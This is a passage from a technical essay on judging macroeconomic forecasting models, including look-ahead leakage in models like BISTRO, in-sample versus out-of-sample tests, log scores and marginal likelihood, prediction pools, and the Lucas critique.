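A model's lead during crises is the hardest result to interpret, because we would expect it both from a flexible model when linear relationships break down and from a model whose training data included the crises. MACROCAST, which had no data from the future, also made its largest gains over the autoregression around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. This makes it more plausible that Chronos-2's lead comes from flexibility rather than from having seen the outcomes, but the benchmarks differ and neither result is conclusive.

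BISTRO, the BIS model, starts from MOIRAI and adds training on 4,925 macroeconomic series from 63 economies. Koyuncu and colleagues test it on 1995, 2005, 2015 and the years from 2023, and for each test they train on all the other years from 1984 to 2024. By the standards of economic forecasting, this design leaks future information, although they regard it as free of leakage because no test year is in the training data. In the test for 1995, the training data include the three decades that followed, when US inflation mostly stayed low, whereas a forecaster in 1995 could only guess that the fall of the early 1990s would last.

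*BISTRO*, a companion article in the BIS's quarterly review, reports that the model correctly predicted the persistence of the 2021 inflation surge, while standard benchmarks projected a return to the mean. Under the split just described, 2021 and 2022 are training years. Unless the BIS trained a separate version on earlier data for that exercise, the model had the surge in its training data, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would have forecast inflation in 2021.

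### Densities without scores

These models produce more than point forecasts. MACROCAST gives nine quantiles, from the value that the outcome should fall below 10 percent of the time to the one it should fall below 90 percent of the time. Its training minimises the pinball loss, which for a quantile forecast $q$ at probability $\tau$ is

$$\rho_\tau = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

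If the forecast 90 percent quantile for inflation is 4 percent, the loss is 0.9 for an outcome of 5 percent and 0.1 for an outcome of 3 percent. Averaging the loss over all quantile levels $\tau$ and doubling it gives the CRPS, so the nine quantiles would allow an approximate density comparison with a Bayesian VAR. But Carriero and colleagues score only the median, as a point forecast, and Chen and Wang's comparison on a small macroeconomic panel also uses point forecasts.

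The nine quantiles would not show how well the model handles extremes. They put the chance that unemployment will exceed the top quantile at one in ten, but they don't show how far above it the rate might go. BISTRO produces its final forecasts from 25 random draws, and the largest typically falls near the 96th percentile. Neither output is enough to calculate a reliable log score for a month like April 2020.

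## From a forecast record to a judgement about the model

When one model has had the smallest errors over a long window, researchers often conclude that it is the better model of the economy. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The lead is too large to come from luck or from trying many models.
2. The lead comes from the model itself, rather than from how the researcher estimated it or how much data there was.
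3. The lead would continue outside the window.
4. Accurate forecasts are what the researcher needs from the model.

Tests of one or many forecast comparisons help assess whether a model's lead is due to luck, though they have little power with a few decades of quarterly data. The reversals after the mid-1980s show that a lead may not last. Even a real and lasting lead may not identify the better model, because an incorrect model can forecast better than a correct one.

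### A correct model can lose

Costantini and Kunst simulated a variable that depends on its own last value and on the last shock:

$$X_t = \phi X_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t - \theta\varepsilon_{t-1}.$$

For many combinations of $\phi$ and $\theta$, they estimated this equation and a simpler one that leaves out the last shock on 50 or 100 observations, then forecast the next value with each. Over a sizable part of the range, the simpler equation forecast better even though $\theta$ was not zero, because the correct equation has an extra coefficient to estimate. This part of the range shrank as the sample grew. A researcher with 100 observations could therefore choose the equation that forecasts next quarter best and still be wrong about how the data arose.

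Clark and McCracken (2009), in *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability*, turn the distinction into a test that needs no held-out data. It checks whether a variable has predictive content and whether the data can estimate that content precisely enough to improve a forecast. In the earlier choice between predicting zero and predicting the sample average, the average is the better forecast only if the true mean is larger than the standard error of the sample average. An ordinary t-test at the 5 percent level tests whether the mean is zero, and rejects beyond 1.96. If the mean is exactly one standard error, the t-statistic is centred on 1, so a test of whether the mean is worth estimating needs a critical value of about 2.65.

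### Diebold's objection

Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts whose origin may be unknown. Diebold accepts part of the blame for its use to compare models, because their 1995 paper briefly suggested it in the conclusion. He argues that better methods exist for choosing a model, all of which use the whole sample to estimate and compare the models.

For two nested linear models with normal errors, the larger of which is correct, the best method is the F-test:

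$$F = \frac{(SSR_1 - SSR_2)/q}{SSR_2/(T-k)}.$$

$SSR_1$ and $SSR_2$ are the sums of squared residuals of the smaller and larger models, $q$ is the number of extra coefficients, $k$ is the number of coefficients in the larger model and $T$ is the sample size. No other test at the same significance level has a better chance of detecting the extra coefficients. A Bayesian would instead compare the models' marginal likelihoods, the probability of all the observed data under each model. Their ratio is the Bayes factor, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the odds after seeing the data.

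For a choice among many models, Diebold points to two information criteria. In a linear regression they amount to multiplying the in-sample mean squared error by a penalty that grows with the number of coefficients:

$$AIC = e^{2k/T}\,MSE, \qquad SIC = T^{k/T}\,MSE.$$

AIC is the Akaike criterion, and SIC is the Schwarz criterion, which approximates a comparison of marginal likelihoods. Hansen and Timmermann explain Akaike's penalty. If the noise has variance 1, $k$ useless coefficients lower the sum of squared errors by $k$ on average in the data used for estimation, and raise it by $k$ in a new sample of the same size. The penalty of $2k$ makes up for the difference.

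Suppose a researcher has 152 quarters of data and compares an inflation autoregression with 3 coefficients to a VAR equation with 7. The table shows how much the VAR equation must lower the in-sample error to be preferred, and roughly how often it would be preferred if its four extra variables were useless.

| Rule | Required fall in mean squared error | Chance of accepting four useless variables |
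|---|---|---|
| Higher adjusted $R^2$ | 2.7% | 41% |
| AIC | 5.1% | 10% |
| F-test at the 5 percent level | 6.3% | 5% |
| SIC | 12.4% | under 0.1% |

Adjusted $R^2$, a common measure of fit, gives little protection against overfitting, while the other three rules give a good deal without holding out any quarters.

Diebold concedes that choosing the model with the lowest out-of-sample MSFE can work in very large samples, where the discarded data no longer matter and the method will find the true model if it is among the candidates. But SIC does the same, is easier to compute and uses all the data. Holding data out also gives the researcher another choice to search over, the split date. Diebold still sees a use for out-of-sample comparisons in studying particular episodes, for example to see whether a model's advantage comes from recessions or expansions. He adds that such studies should use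 the data vintages available at the time, which most do not.

### Does holding data out prevent data mining?

Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, dispute a common explanation for why a predictor can be significant in the full sample but fail out of sample. Many researchers distrust such predictors and blame data mining, the practice of trying many predictors and reporting the one that worked. Inoue and Kilian (2002) set out the argument in an earlier version of the article.

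A test is unreliable here if it gives more false alarms than its significance level allows. Adding a useless variable does not make an in-sample test unreliable, because the critical values of t-tests and F-tests already allow for the better fit. Data mining makes both in-sample and out-of-sample tests unreliable. Once an out-of-sample exercise is finished, the researcher knows how each model performed on the held-out quarters and can try another predictor. The same problem arises without any deliberate search if several researchers each test a different predictor and journals publish only the significant results.

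Both in-sample and out-of-sample tests need a larger critical value to allow for the search over predictors. After that correction, the two are equally reliable in large samples, so the choice depends on power. Inoue and Kilian simulated this for one slow-moving predictor, with the first forecast made after 30 to 70 percent of the sample. The in-sample tests had more power in every setting. When they added a second, useless predictor and corrected for the search, a one-sided in-sample t-test still had more power in every setting, but the in-sample F-test sometimes had less power than out-of-sample tests estimated on an expanding sample.

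The example with the sample average shows the loss of power. Suppose the true mean is 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 152 quarters. A t-test on all of them at the 5 percent level rejects a mean of zero in 69 percent of samples. Suppose instead that the researcher estimates the mean once, on the first 88 quarters, and applies the Clark–West test to forecasts of the other 64. The smaller model always predicts zero, so the adjusted loss differential in each quarter is twice the product of the outcome and the average of the first 88 quarters. That average is constant, so it affects only the sign of the t-statistic. The test is therefore a t-test on the last 64 quarters, and it rejects a mean of zero in only 47 percent of samples.

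Hansen and Timmermann defend the common distrust of in-sample results on different grounds. Researchers seldom correct their critical values for having searched over many models. In simulations without that correction, a researcher who picks the best regression from 25 useless candidate variables beats the true model by a statistically significant margin more than 70 percent of the time in sample, and far less often out of sample. Both arguments are right, because the estimation noise that makes it harder for large models to win out-of-sample tests by luck also makes those tests miss real relationships. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both kinds of result, because a model that forecasts well but fits badly in sample has probably been lucky.

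### Why the record still matters

Rossi agrees with Diebold that an in-sample test may be better for a researcher who wants to test a specific feature of a model. She still calls out-of-sample forecasts a "reality check", mainly because economic relationships change.

The two sides ask different questions, most clearly when there is structural change. Inoue and Kilian note that if a predictor mattered in only part of the sample, an F-test on the whole sample will still detect it given enough data, whereas an out-of-sample test may not. The exception is an effect that reverses sign exactly halfway through, so that the two halves cancel. They count this as an advantage of the F-test, which it is for a researcher asking whether unemployment has ever helped to predict inflation, but it is a drawback for a forecaster in 1995. If the link was strong until 1983 and then vanished, the F-test would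 correctly detect the earlier link, but a forecaster who relied on it would do worse than a naive rule.

Hansen and Timmermann argue that the Diebold–Mariano test is a weak test of whether a coefficient is zero, but that users of forecasts want to know how accurate a method was when it had only the data available at the time. Full-sample statistics do not measure that. The AIC estimates accuracy on new data from the same process, so it is of limited help if the process has changed.

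### The same sum with a later start

For Bayesian models the two camps are closer than they appear, because the marginal likelihood is itself a forecast record. The probability of two observations is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applying this rule to the whole sample and taking logs gives

$$\ln p(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

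Each term on the right is the log score of a one-quarter-ahead density forecast from a model estimated on the data before that quarter. *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models* (Geweke, 1994) uses this decomposition to calculate posterior odds, and *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) uses it to describe the log score as a measure of a model's out-of-sample track record. The log Bayes factor between two models is the total difference in their log scores since the first observation.

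Forecast comparisons start later. If the first forecast comes after $t_0$ quarters, the sum of log scores is

$$\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = \ln p(y_1,\dots,y_T) - \ln p(y_1,\dots,y_{t_0}).$$

It is the marginal likelihood without its first $t_0$ terms, which depend most on the prior because there are few data to outweigh it.

For example, suppose two researchers use the same model, in which a variable fluctuates around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 1. Both centre their prior for the mean on zero, but one prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 100. If the first observation is 1, its log score is −1.52 under the first prior and −5.52 under the second, because the second prior spreads its probability over a much wider range. If the first 40 observations average 1, the total gap after them is 4.1 points, which favours the first version by 60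 to 1. The two versions then give almost identical forecasts, centred on 0.98 and 1.00, and the gap hardly changes over the next 152 quarters as long as the average stays at 1. A comparison that starts in quarter 41 would therefore show almost no difference between them.

Whether to leave out those early quarters depends on whether the prior expresses the researcher's real beliefs. If it does, the early scores are evidence about those beliefs, and dropping the scores wastes data, as Diebold says. But few researchers can write down considered beliefs about dozens of VAR coefficients. Gustafsson and Villani (2026) warn in *Log predictive density score estimation in the presence of outliers* that a carelessly chosen part of the prior could then determine the result of the comparison. They prefer to use the first part of the sample to make the prior more reasonable, and score only the rest.

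The equality holds only for one-quarter-ahead log scores of all the variables together, from a model re-estimated on an expanding sample of unrevised data. Clark's real-time scores from rolling windows do not add up to a marginal likelihood, and neither do eight-quarter-ahead scores, scores for inflation alone, or the CRPS. Where the equality holds, a log score can also be computed by subtracting one marginal likelihood from another. Gustafsson and Villani found this far more accurate in their tests than averaging forecast densities over posterior draws, the method recommended earlier for log scores. They show that when the outcome is extreme, a few draws dominate the average, so the score is very noisy and on average too low, which can change the ranking of models. This matters for any record that includes April 2020.

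### When every model on the list is wrong

Posterior odds rest on the assumption that one of the listed models is true, as Diebold acknowledges in a footnote. Geweke and Amisano show that even if all the models are wrong, the posterior probability of the one closest to the truth goes to one as data accumulate, and that of every other model goes to zero. A weighted average of the models' densities, which they call a prediction pool, can still forecast better than any single model.

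Suppose model A gives the outcome a density of 0.4 in each of 120 calm quarters and 0.01 in each of 30 turbulent ones, while model B gives 0.2 and 0.1. A's total log score is 14 points higher, so a Bayesian who began with equal odds would favour A by more than a million to one. But B's wider densities score better in turbulent quarters, and a researcher who dropped B would lose that protection. A pool with a weight of 0.69 on A and 0.31 on B scores 20 points higher than A alone.

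In daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005, Geweke and Amisano found that models that were clearly inferior on their own had positive weights in the best pools, and that the pools substantially outperformed their best members. *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns* (Geweke and Amisano, 2010) compared five models of the same returns and found that log scores and PITs each revealed strengths and weaknesses in the models that the other did not.

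### When good policy hides a good model

McLeay and Tenreyro's argument, that successful policy can make unemployment useless for predicting inflation, is easy to check with numbers. Suppose that inflation next quarter is

$$\pi_{t+1} = 2 - 0.5\,u_t + s_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where $u$ is how far unemployment is above normal, $s$ is a cost pressure that the central bank can see, such as a rise in import prices, and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable. Let $s$ have variance 1 and $\varepsilon$ variance 0.25, and suppose for simplicity that the bank can set unemployment at once.

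If the bank wants inflation of 2 percent, it lets unemployment rise by 2 points for each point of cost pressure, which cancels the effect of that pressure on inflation. Inflation is then 2 percent plus noise and is uncorrelated with unemployment. If the bank also cares about jobs and offsets only half of the pressure, unemployment rises by 1 point for each point of pressure. Inflation is then $2 + 0.5u_t$ plus noise, so a regression gives unemployment an effect of the right size with the wrong sign. The table shows the MSFE of four forecasts under these two policies and a third in which unemployment has a variance of 1 and is independent of cost pressure.

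| Forecast | Full offset | Half offset | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 percent | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| $2 - 0.5u$, the true effect of unemployment | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| $2 + 0.5u$, the regression under half offset | 1.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| $2 - 0.5u + s$, the complete equation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under full offset, the complete equation is only as accurate as a constant forecast. In practice it could not match even that, because unemployment and cost pressure move in exact proportion, so no regression could separate their effects.

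Phillips curves may therefore have forecast less accurately than naive rules after 1984 because the link between unemployment and inflation weakened, because the Federal Reserve became better at using it, or both. Forecast errors alone cannot separate these explanations. A researcher would need changes in unemployment that were not a response to expected inflation.

### When a wrong model forecasts well

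The half-offset column also contains the opposite case, the equation $2 + 0.5u$, which has half the MSFE of the constant forecast and would beat it in a long comparison. Someone who used the equation to guide policy would advise lowering unemployment to reduce inflation, but doing so would raise inflation. If the bank stopped responding to cost pressure, the equation's MSFE would rise ninefold and it would lose to the constant.

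Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made this a general objection to using forecasting models to choose policies. Households and firms base their decisions partly on what they expect, so a new policy that changes their expectations also changes the coefficients that describe their behaviour.

One of Lucas's examples is consumption. Households spend a fraction $k$ of their expected long-run income, which they estimate from a weighted average of past income, much as the trend-plus-noise model estimates trend inflation. With $k = 0.9$, weights that fall by 35 percent with each quarter further back, and a quarterly discount factor of 0.99, an extra 100 dollars of income raises spending by 32 dollars in the same quarter. An equation with these coefficients will forecast well as long as income keeps behaving as it did. If the government announces a single payment of 100 dollars, households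 know it will not recur, so their long-run income rises by about 1 dollar and their spending by 90 cents. If it announces a permanent payment of 100 dollars every quarter, they spend 90 dollars more at once, but the equation predicts an immediate rise of 32 dollars in both cases.

Lucas accepted that the models of the time forecast well. He attributed their success partly to intercept correction, and compared the practice to a model whose coefficients follow a random walk. Such a model can have small errors one quarter ahead, but the uncertainty of its predictions grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. He also suggested that some of the drift in the coefficients comes from people adapting their decisions to changes in the economy.

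Drifting-parameter VARs use the same random walk. After a change of policy, such a VAR would make large errors for a while, then smaller ones as its coefficients adjusted, and over several decades it might still have the best forecast record of any model. But its coefficients could reflect the effects of the new policy only once there were data produced under it, and the central bank has to decide before those data exist.
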